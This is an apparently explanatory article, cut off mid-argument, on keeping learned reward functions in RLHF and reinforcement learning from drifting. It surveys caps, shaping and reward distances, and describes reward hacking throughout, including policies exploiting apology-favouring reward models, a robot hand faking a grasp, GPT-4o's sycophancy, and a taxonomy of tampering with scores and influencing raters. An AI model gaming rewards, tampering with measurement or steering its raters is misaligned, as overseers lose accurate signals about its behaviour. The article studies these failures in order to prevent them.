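# Limiting how reward functions change as they learn

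## Why a reward function must adapt, and what goes wrong when it does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and shifts towards the actions that earn higher numbers. The *policy* is the system in training, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action or response. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the number. In a board game the reward function is easy to write, since it can give a point for a win and nothing for a loss. For most useful work, nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can program a simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings, but a robot that maximises the formula will often do something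 other than the chore.

Language models also lack a ready-made reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) matches text generation to every part of the standard formal description of reinforcement learning except the reward. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and taking the action appends it to the text. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and code, but no program can determine whether an explanation is helpful or a summary fair. Designers therefore build a *reward model*, a learned function that scores the policy's outputs and stands in for human judgement. The *true reward* is what the designers actually want, and nobody can compute it directly.

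### Learning a reward from people

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the 2017 version, people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices while the policy trained on the model's predictions. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

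*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, carried the method over to a large language model. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example responses, and the model learned to imitate them. Next the model produced between four and nine responses to a prompt and the contractors ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model then learned from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 device for turning comparisons into scores:

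$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the other response. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

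The policy then trains against the reward model, with a penalty for straying. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model after it has been trained to imitate the human examples. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its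 unit is the nat. The number $\tau$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. With $\tau = 0.1$, a policy that has moved 10 nats from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ scores higher than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ only if it has gained more than one point of average reward.

### The frozen reward model

Suppose the designers now leave the reward model unchanged and train the policy for as long as its score keeps rising. The reward model learned from responses written by an earlier policy. Training pushes the current policy towards responses that score well, and some of these are unlike any in the comparison data. The reward model's scores for such responses are unreliable, and training favours the ones it scores too high. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that a reward model can predict unseen human choices accurately and still make a poor target, because its error can be small on average but large on the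 responses that optimisation favours.

The errors can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, markdown formatting and emojis among the cues that policies have exploited for reward. It also describes a reward model that scored apologies too highly after its initial training. The policy learned to produce apologies and repeated them until the training run collapsed.

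In an earlier case, involving the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless rallies repeating the same sequence of shots. Careless raters can't explain the result, because the comparisons came from a program with access to the game's real score. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned behavior for which the missing part mattered.

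In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect that these anecdotes describe and plotted it as curves. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest.

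The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, which is the pattern that researchers call *overoptimisation*. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score $R$ followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much true reward early optimisation adds, and $\beta$ measures how fast that benefit declines as optimisation continues. True reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Optimising past that point makes the policy worse while its measured score improves. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted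 the results up to 60,000.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy's highest score was 0.90, for a sentence about tornadoes that the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, though, and the top answer of 30,000, which was about potholes, scored well on both models.

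Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline, while a policy five times larger peaked at almost the same divergence. In this set-up, the KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

They attribute the fall in true reward mostly to the proxy's behaviour outside its training data. If the proxy equalled the true reward plus some well-behaved random noise, selecting for high proxy scores would waste effort on the noise, but the true reward would still rise slowly. Suppose instead that longer answers were better in every example the proxy learned from. The proxy extrapolates that longer is always better, and the policy pads its answers well past the point of usefulness. More examples like the original ones would do little to fix this, so the reward model needs labels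 for the kind of answers the policy now produces.

The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and the study warned that its curves might not apply to systems that could. The basic pattern has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, and a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

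### The evaluator that drifts

So the reward model has to keep learning, most simply through repeated rounds of human labelling. But it can also learn the wrong thing, because feedback can be flawed for ordinary reasons. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand that trained on human feedback and learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball, because that satisfied the people watching. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in the raters' condition can affect the reward model and, through it, the odds of one response over another. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in real systems.

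A made-up example shows how errors that look small each month can add up. A help-desk assistant starts with a reward model that scores a correct answer two points above a bare apology, which gives the answer an 88% chance of winning a comparison. The designers refit the reward model each month and, to save money, take 80% of the labels from the current reward model. The other 20% come from a customer form that records only complaints. Nobody complains about an apology, so those labels always favour it. The answer's chance of winning falls to 70% after one month, 56% after two and 45% after three, at which point the apology outranks the correct answer.

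The policy then makes the problem worse by switching to apologies. Nearly every new comparison is between two apologies, so the comparisons stop providing the evidence that could restore the correct answer. A household robot judged by the same complaints form would score highest by standing still, because it would then never break a plate.

A reward function in this condition is *trivially satisfiable*, meaning that a policy can earn the maximum score, or very nearly, without doing the task. There is some fixed response $y_0$ whose score $r(x,y_0)$ lies within a small margin of the best available score for almost every prompt $x$. In the extreme case, the reward function gives every response the same score, so every policy is optimal and there is no signal to train on. *Reward drift*, the accumulated change in a reward function away from the true reward, can at its worst make the function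 trivially satisfiable. Routine monitoring may well miss this because the policy's average score looks healthy and the reward model predicts its latest labels accurately. Both measures depend on the same contaminated feedback.

A related but much milder failure occurred in April 2025, when an update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and user trials had looked good, though a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began rolling back the update within days. Because people chose to add the signal and no evaluator rewrote itself during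 training, the episode is evidence of how easily agreeable feedback dilutes a reward, but provides little evidence about runaway drift.

### What a designer can limit

Proposals to keep a learning reward under control put limits on different quantities, and discussions often run them together.

| Quantity limited | Typical form | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the reward | Every score lies between −1 and 1 | The top score can migrate to an apology |
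| Change in the reward | A new score stays within a set distance of the old one | Flaws in the old reward survive |
| Change in the policy | A KL penalty, or a cap on each training step | The reward can be badly wrong, and the policy approaches it slowly |

The 2017 experiments used two of these limits. Christiano and colleagues clipped rewards in the Atari games, so that in effect only the sign mattered, and trained their simulated robots with an algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the last. Neither limited how much the reward model could change when new comparisons came in. The limits can also interfere with each other. A cap on policy change can leave the agent exploring too little when its reward is shifting, so the team had to adjust the setting that encourages varied actions.

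Any limit on change also needs a starting point to measure from. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm InstructGPT used, restricts each update relative to the policy just before it, whereas the KL penalty in the objective above measures change from a fixed model, called an *anchor*. In the help-desk example, a rule that let the answer's chance of winning shift by at most 20 percentage points from one month to the next would have approved every refit, but the same limit measured from the original reward model would have blocked the second refit.

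### Exploiting, tampering and influencing

A policy can come by undeserved reward in more than one way, and a limit that stops one may do nothing about another.

*Exploitation* means behaving in a way that scores well under the current reward function but poorly under the true reward. The help-desk assistant apologises because the current reward model overrates apologies. The system works as designed, but the design is flawed. *Tampering* means interfering with the measurement. The assistant overwrites the file that stores its scores, or disables a test whose result counts towards its reward. *Influence* means acting in a way that changes what the reward function later learns. The assistant shows raters the kind of response that will lead the next reward model to favour apologies. The scores are then genuine outputs of a reward function that the assistant helped to shape.

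These failures can overlap in practice. The robot hand exploited its human judges, but once their mistaken labels are used to train the next reward model, it has influenced that model too. RLHF always involves some influence, because the comparisons come from the policy's own outputs, and a frozen reward model lacks such fresh examples of current behaviour. Influence becomes a problem when the agent can steer the learning to raise its own score, and there are formal results on when a learning process allows this. Capping how far the reward function may change reduces what an agent can gain through influence. It doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw the reward function already has, or from bypassing the reward function by writing its own score into the log.

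## A fixed reward plus a capped adjustable term

A simple way to let a reward function learn while limiting its drift is to split it into two parts:

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + d(s,a), \qquad -b \le d(s,a) \le b$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action. The designers set $r_0$ before training and never change it, so it acts as the anchor. The term $d$ keeps learning from new feedback, and $b$ caps how much it can raise or lower any score. For the help-desk assistant, $r_0$ could be the original reward model and $d$ a correction learned from later customer feedback. A designer can easily enforce the cap in software by passing the raw output of $d$ through a function that levels off at $-b$ and $b$, so that training can't push the correction past the limit.

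### What the cap guarantees

The usual way to total rewards over many steps is to multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and add up the results. A policy's *return* is the average total it earns under this rule. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

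Because $d$ stays between $-b$ and $b$, it can raise or lower any policy's return by at most $b/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi_0$ be a best policy for $r_0$ alone and $\hat\pi$ a best policy for the combined reward $r$. Write $J_0$ and $J_d$ for the returns that the two parts contribute. Since $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the sum, it does at least as well on the sum as $\pi_0$ does:

$$J_0(\hat\pi) + J_d(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_0(\pi_0) + J_d(\pi_0)$$

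Rearranging gives

$$J_0(\pi_0) - J_0(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J_d(\hat\pi) - J_d(\pi_0) \;\le\; \frac{2b}{1-\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is the $r_0$-return that the designers give up by training on $r$ instead of $r_0$. A one-step task, such as writing a single reply, has only one reward, so the limit is $2b$.

With $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 20. If $r_0$ runs from 0 to 1, returns run from 0 to 100, so the worst case is a fifth of the range. That fraction is $2b$ whatever the discount factor, so at $b = 0.5$ the bound covers the whole range and rules nothing out. No proof can lower this bound. For example, suppose $r_0$ scores two replies at 0.2 and 0, again with $b = 0.1$. If $d$ lowers the better reply by 0.1 and raises the worse one by 0.1, they tie, and a policy that picks the worse one loses exactly $2b$.

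Real training seldom finds the best policy. If the policy it finds falls $\varepsilon$ short of the best return under $r$, the same algebra adds $\varepsilon$ to the limit. The proof doesn't depend on where $d$ comes from. It holds even if $d$ learns from careless or malicious raters, $d$ changes while the agent is acting, or the agent influences what $d$ learns, as long as every value of $d$ stays within the cap.

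### What the cap costs

The guarantee applies to losses measured by $r_0$, which is only a stand-in for the true reward. Suppose a flawed $r_0$ gives a bare apology 1.0 and a correct answer 0.4, and $b = 0.2$. Even with perfect feedback, $d$ can only lower the apology's score to 0.8 and raise the answer's to 0.6, so the apology still scores higher. If the apology's true reward is 0, $r_0$ overrates it by 1.0, and $d$, capped at 0.2, can remove only a fifth of that error.

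Exploits already present in $r_0$ persist in the same way. In the riddle experiment by Gao and colleagues, a correction capped at 0.2 would have closed less than a sixth of the gap between the proxy's score for the tornado sentence and the gold model's. The guarantee doesn't help here, because it only limits how low the new policy's $r_0$-return can be, and a policy that exploits $r_0$ has a high $r_0$-return.

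The choice of $b$ therefore depends on which part of the reward the designer expects to be more trustworthy. Feedback can change the order of two responses, for better or worse, only if they differ by less than $2b$ under $r_0$. So a designer who fears that the reward will become trivially satisfiable should set $r_0$ so that real work scores more than $2b$ above idling, apologising and any other empty response. Designers can do this only for the empty responses they think of in advance.

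### Small steps add up

The cap needs to apply to the total change, because small updates can add up to a large one even if each is easy to review. Suppose the reward function scores doing the task at 1 and idling at 0, and each update may move any score by at most 0.05. Biased feedback lowers the task's score and raises idling's score by the full 0.05 each time. After 10 updates, both score 0.5. After 11, the task scores 0.45 and idling 0.55, so the best policy is to idle, although every update stayed within the limit.

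If each score can move by at most 0.45 in total, the task's score never drops below 0.55 and idling's never rises above 0.45, however many updates follow. Any total cap below 0.5 also keeps the task's score above idling's.

After $n$ updates of at most $c$ each, a score can have moved by as much as $nc$, so the guarantee weakens with each update, to $2nc/(1-\gamma)$ after $n$ of them. Smaller steps only delay the reversal. With a limit of 0.01 per update, idling wins after 51 updates instead of 11. Penalties on each learning step have the same problem unless something also keeps the reward close to a fixed reference.

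Shrinking the limit on each update can cap the total change, if the limit shrinks fast enough. Halving it after every update, starting from 0.05, keeps the total below 0.1 forever. If the limit instead falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its starting value, and so on, the total can grow indefinitely. The limits first add up to more than 0.5 at update 12,367.

Once $d$ reaches a total cap, it can't move any further in that direction, even if customers' needs have changed. The designers can then adopt the current $r$ as a new $r_0$, which lets $d$ change by the full cap again. But if they do this every month, the cap only limits each month's change, and the reward can drift any distance over time. Replacing $r_0$ must therefore be a separate decision, based on evidence other than the feedback that pushed $d$ to the cap.

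### Large changes that do no harm, and small ones that do

The cap limits how far scores can move, which is an imperfect guide to how much behaviour will change. Suppose the task scores 1 and idling scores 0, and an update multiplies every score by ten. The task's score rises by 9, far beyond any sensible cap, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Now suppose the task scores 0.01 and idling scores −0.01, and an update swaps them. Neither score moves by more than 0.02, but the best policy is now to idle. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the general point that any positive multiple of a reward function ranks all policies as the original does, while a tiny positive multiple and its negative are close in value but rank policies in opposite orders.

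The swap doesn't contradict the guarantee, since idling loses only 0.02 of $r_0$-return. Whether that loss is small in practice depends on how the designers chose the scale. A cap in points protects important outcomes only if $r_0$ separates them by wide margins. Rescaling the reward isn't always harmless either. With a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty rate $\tau$ by ten, so the policy strays further from the reference policy.

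### Bonuses that preserve the best policy

Some adjustable terms can be very large without changing which policy is best. They come from *reward shaping*, the practice of adding bonuses for progress so that an agent doesn't have to find a distant goal by chance. Agents can exploit a carelessly designed bonus. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal instead learned to ride in a loop, collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

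Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of bonus that rules this out. Give each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. For the cyclist, this could be minus the distance to the goal. For moving from $s$ to the next situation $s'$, the agent then receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Take $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity. Riding ten metres closer to the goal earns 10 points and riding back costs 10, so a loop earns nothing. With discounting, the bonuses along a path are

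$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first is left over. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Even if the potentials run to thousands of points, which would make the $2b/(1-\gamma)$ limit useless, the real loss is zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

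The same cancellation prevents these bonuses from correcting $r_0$, because they never change the ranking of policies. If $r_0$ gives too high a rank to policies that apologize, adding a potential won't change that. A potential helps an agent learn faster what $r_0$ already rewards, so designers who want to fix $r_0$ still need something like the capped term $d$.

#### Potentials that change during training

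A reward that adapts needs potentials that adapt too. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the cancellation survives if each potential enters the sum at the value it had when the agent visited the situation:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

In one experiment, an agent learned to navigate a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost a point per step and gained 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a square, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the shaping reward never stabilized. The agent took longer to learn but still found the 41-step route. Before this, some researchers had believed that an agent's behavior couldn't stabilize until its reward stopped changing.

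The proof has conditions that are easy to break. Behboudian and colleagues examined a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that learns potentials from any advice a person gives. In that method the potential depends on the action as well as the situation, so the leftover term differs between actions and can change which one looks best. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this bias comes from the current potential, whatever its starting value, so starting all potentials at zero does not prevent it, contrary to what Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued. On a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent never settled on the best route, even with much more exploration.

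Adding the current potential back when the agent chooses its action restores the guarantee. But an agent using this repaired method learned more slowly than one without advice, even when the advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues had more success when they left the reward unchanged and let the advice directly influence the agent's choice of actions, reducing that influence to zero over time. They also note that in tasks that end, the final situation must have a potential of zero. Otherwise, a leftover term remains that the agent may be able to affect.

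#### Potentials over the whole training history

Many useful bonuses, such as one for seeing something new, depend on what the agent has learned so far. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory to these bonuses by defining the potential $\phi(h)$ on the entire training history $h$ instead of the present situation. (A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, is a formal model in which the agent's knowledge is part of the situation.) The main result for ordinary reinforcement learning requires that $\phi$ is bounded and never decreases. Then for any margin $\varepsilon$, there is a point in training after which every policy that is optimal for the shaped reward achieves a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, measured without the bonus.

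This argument is another form of a total cap. A quantity that never falls and has an upper bound can rise by $\varepsilon$ or more only a limited number of times. After the last such rise, no policy can gain as much as $\varepsilon$ from the bonus, so exploiting it is no longer worthwhile.

In one test, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, which cannot exceed 100, the agent explored more and then settled on the rewarded lever. A bonus for varied recent behaviour has no such ceiling, and with it the agent kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

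Lidayan and colleagues also used Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A bonus for distance from the valley floor taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting bonuses. An ordinary potential based on that distance neither helped nor hurt the agent. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

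These bonuses resist exploitation only relative to the underlying reward. The theorem guarantees good behaviour eventually but gives no bound on how long it takes, and designers still have to convert each bonus to the required form by hand.

### Measuring how far a reward has moved

With a separate term $d$, the designers know the largest possible change because they set the cap. A reward model retrained as a whole has no such term, so they have to measure the change. The $2b/(1-\gamma)$ guarantee depends on the largest difference between old and new scores over all situations and actions, but nobody can check every possible response from a language model.

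An alternative that takes less compute is the average squared difference between the old and new reward models' scores on a sample, but a rare error barely changes this average. If the new model overrates one response in 10,000 by a full point and agrees with the old one on the rest, the average is 0.0001. The policy then trains on the new scores and may learn to produce that response every time.

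Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores rescaling and shaping. They called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn situations and actions. Adding a potential to $R$ changes the average terms by exactly the opposite amount, so the potential cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

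Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the return lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. Their limit includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a number $K$ that is larger when the sample covers the optimal policies' behaviour poorly. The limit can be very loose. Even when the sample is spread evenly over a small world of 100 situations and 4 actions, their general formula guarantees only that $K$ is at most 40,000.

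Mirage, a reward designed to test the weakness, equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from preference comparisons, in a maze where an agent must go around a wall.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward, random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture of both | True return after training on it |
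|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.19. Mirage looked like the better of the two rewards when judged on random or expert behaviour, but training on it went very badly. Only the mixture reached the bad spot often enough to expose the problem. A designer who checks a new reward model on last month's responses runs much the same risk of missing a problem.

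Broader samples create a different problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's standardising step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance called DARD, which accounts for how the environment behaves.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances that also use the environment's behaviour. They remove shaping and any differences that average out over the possible next situations, divide by the size of what remains, and measure the distance between the results. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. A small distance limits the worst-case loss, as a share of the total range of returns, and a large one means that the loss is large for some pair of policies. Across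 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

This looks like the right quantity to cap, but the proofs cover only finite environments, and estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it at about 0.9, when the correct distance is 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was about 1.7, so they ranked the two correctly even though the values were wrong. Such estimates are good enough for choosing between two candidate updates, but a fixed threshold would reject harmless changes.

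### Clipping and squashing the score

In training language models, designers often limit the reward model's score itself. Very high scores are the ones most likely to be wrong, so the idea is to make them less worth chasing. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of doing this. Their own method replaces the score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

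Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The new reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the policy's response beats the reference. A lead of 5 points gives a reward of 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995, so doubling the lead adds less than 0.01.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for one pass through the data. Another language model then judged its responses against those of the starting model, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

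| What the policy trained on | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid of the score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% |

Clipping failed, and the average response in that run grew to more than three times its original length. The moving average is the likely cause. As the policy finds higher-scoring responses, the average rises and the clipping limits rise with it, so the score has no fixed cap. Fu and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but they found that a fixed ceiling on the score substantially reduced exploitation, and that lower ceilings worked better.

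Squashing also prevented a collapse in a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2. With raw scores, its win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, while the squashed run stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B, neither version collapsed and squashing made little difference. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, a training algorithm without a *critic*, the component that predicts future reward. This supports Fu and colleagues' view that squashing helps largely because huge rewards make the critic's predictions unstable.

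Squashing mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the designers have less need to stop training at exactly the right moment. The best version of the model during a squashed run was not much better than the best during a raw run.

Squashing doesn't distinguish good responses from overrated ones. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, an apology that has the highest raw score for a prompt also has the highest squashed score. A hard ceiling makes the top responses tie, which removes the reason to prefer the exploit but gives no reason to avoid it. Squashing does discourage styles of answer that only occasionally score very high. Suppose one style scores 10 points above the reference 40% of the time and 1 point below it otherwise, while another always scores 1 point above. The first has the higher average raw score, 3.4 to 1, but the lower average squashed score, 0.56 to 0.73. This helps if exploits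 work only some of the time, but much less once the policy can produce them reliably.

Clipping can also undo the protection that potentials provide. Suppose a cyclist approaches the goal in ten steps that earn 1 point each, then rolls back to the start in one step that loses 10 points, for a total of zero. If the designers clip every reward to between −1 and 1, the roll back loses only 1 point and each loop earns 9.

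To limit how much a reward changes as it learns, the designers have to clip the difference between the new score and $r_0$. Limiting the score itself is not enough, because two reward models whose scores all lie between 0 and 1 can still differ by 1 on every response. Then $b$ is 1 in the guarantee, and the permitted loss is larger than the whole range of returns.

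## Trust-region limits on each step of reward learning

When designers retrain a whole reward model, there is no separate correction to cap, but they can still limit how much each update changes the model. Trust-region methods set that limit so that each update provably improves the result, or at least doesn't worsen it, by some fixed measure. Researchers developed these methods for policies. To apply them to rewards, they measured progress using recordings of an expert doing the task.

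### Inferring a reward from an expert

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The approach suits tasks that people can do but can't easily score. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another.

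Behaviour alone doesn't settle the reward. A reward of zero for everything fits any expert, and watching the expert can't reveal potential-based bonuses either. Many current methods narrow the choice by assuming that the expert usually, but not always, picks the better action:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the adjustable parameters of the reward function $r_\theta$. $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including a bonus for keeping later choices random. $V_\theta(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two replies to choose from, the probabilities again follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If a help-desk policy's reward is two points higher for a correct answer than for an apology, the policy answers correctly 88% of the time.

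Learning then means finding parameters that make the expert's recorded actions probable. The objective is the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

For an expert who always answers correctly, $\ell$ is −0.13 when the correct answer scores two points more than the alternative and −0.69 when the two score the same. Higher values are better, so the objective favours a reward that separates correct from incorrect replies over one that scores every reply the same.

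### The 2015 method for policies

Suppose a robot has walked for an hour under its current policy, and its designers want to know whether a changed policy would earn more. They can estimate this from the recording, but the recording covers only the situations that the old policy led to. The more the policy changes, the less the estimate is worth. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the error:

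$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - C_\pi \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C_\pi = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$J(\pi')$ is the new policy's true return, and $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the estimate of that return from the old policy's data. $A_{\max}$ is the largest gap, in any situation, between the value of a single action and the average value of the old policy's actions.

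If $\pi'$ is the old policy, the KL divergence is zero and the estimate is exact, so the right-hand side equals the current return. The designers pick the $\pi'$ that maximizes the right-hand side. That maximum is at least the current return, and the new policy's true return is at least that maximum, so the return never falls, however many times they repeat the step.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, the constant $C_\pi$ is 360. Schulman and colleagues note that a penalty set by the theory would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm instead caps the average KL divergence of each update, which allows larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee. Proximal policy optimisation moves further from the theory and only clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) calls a heuristic. The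 theory is still used in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which takes the 2015 bound as its starting point for language models.

### The same argument for rewards

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, set out to build the counterpart for learned rewards. Their theoretical method, Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), starts with a reward function $r_{\text{old}}$ and the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that is optimal for it, then looks for a new reward function with a higher $\ell$.

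Computing $\ell$ for a candidate reward is expensive, as a known identity shows:

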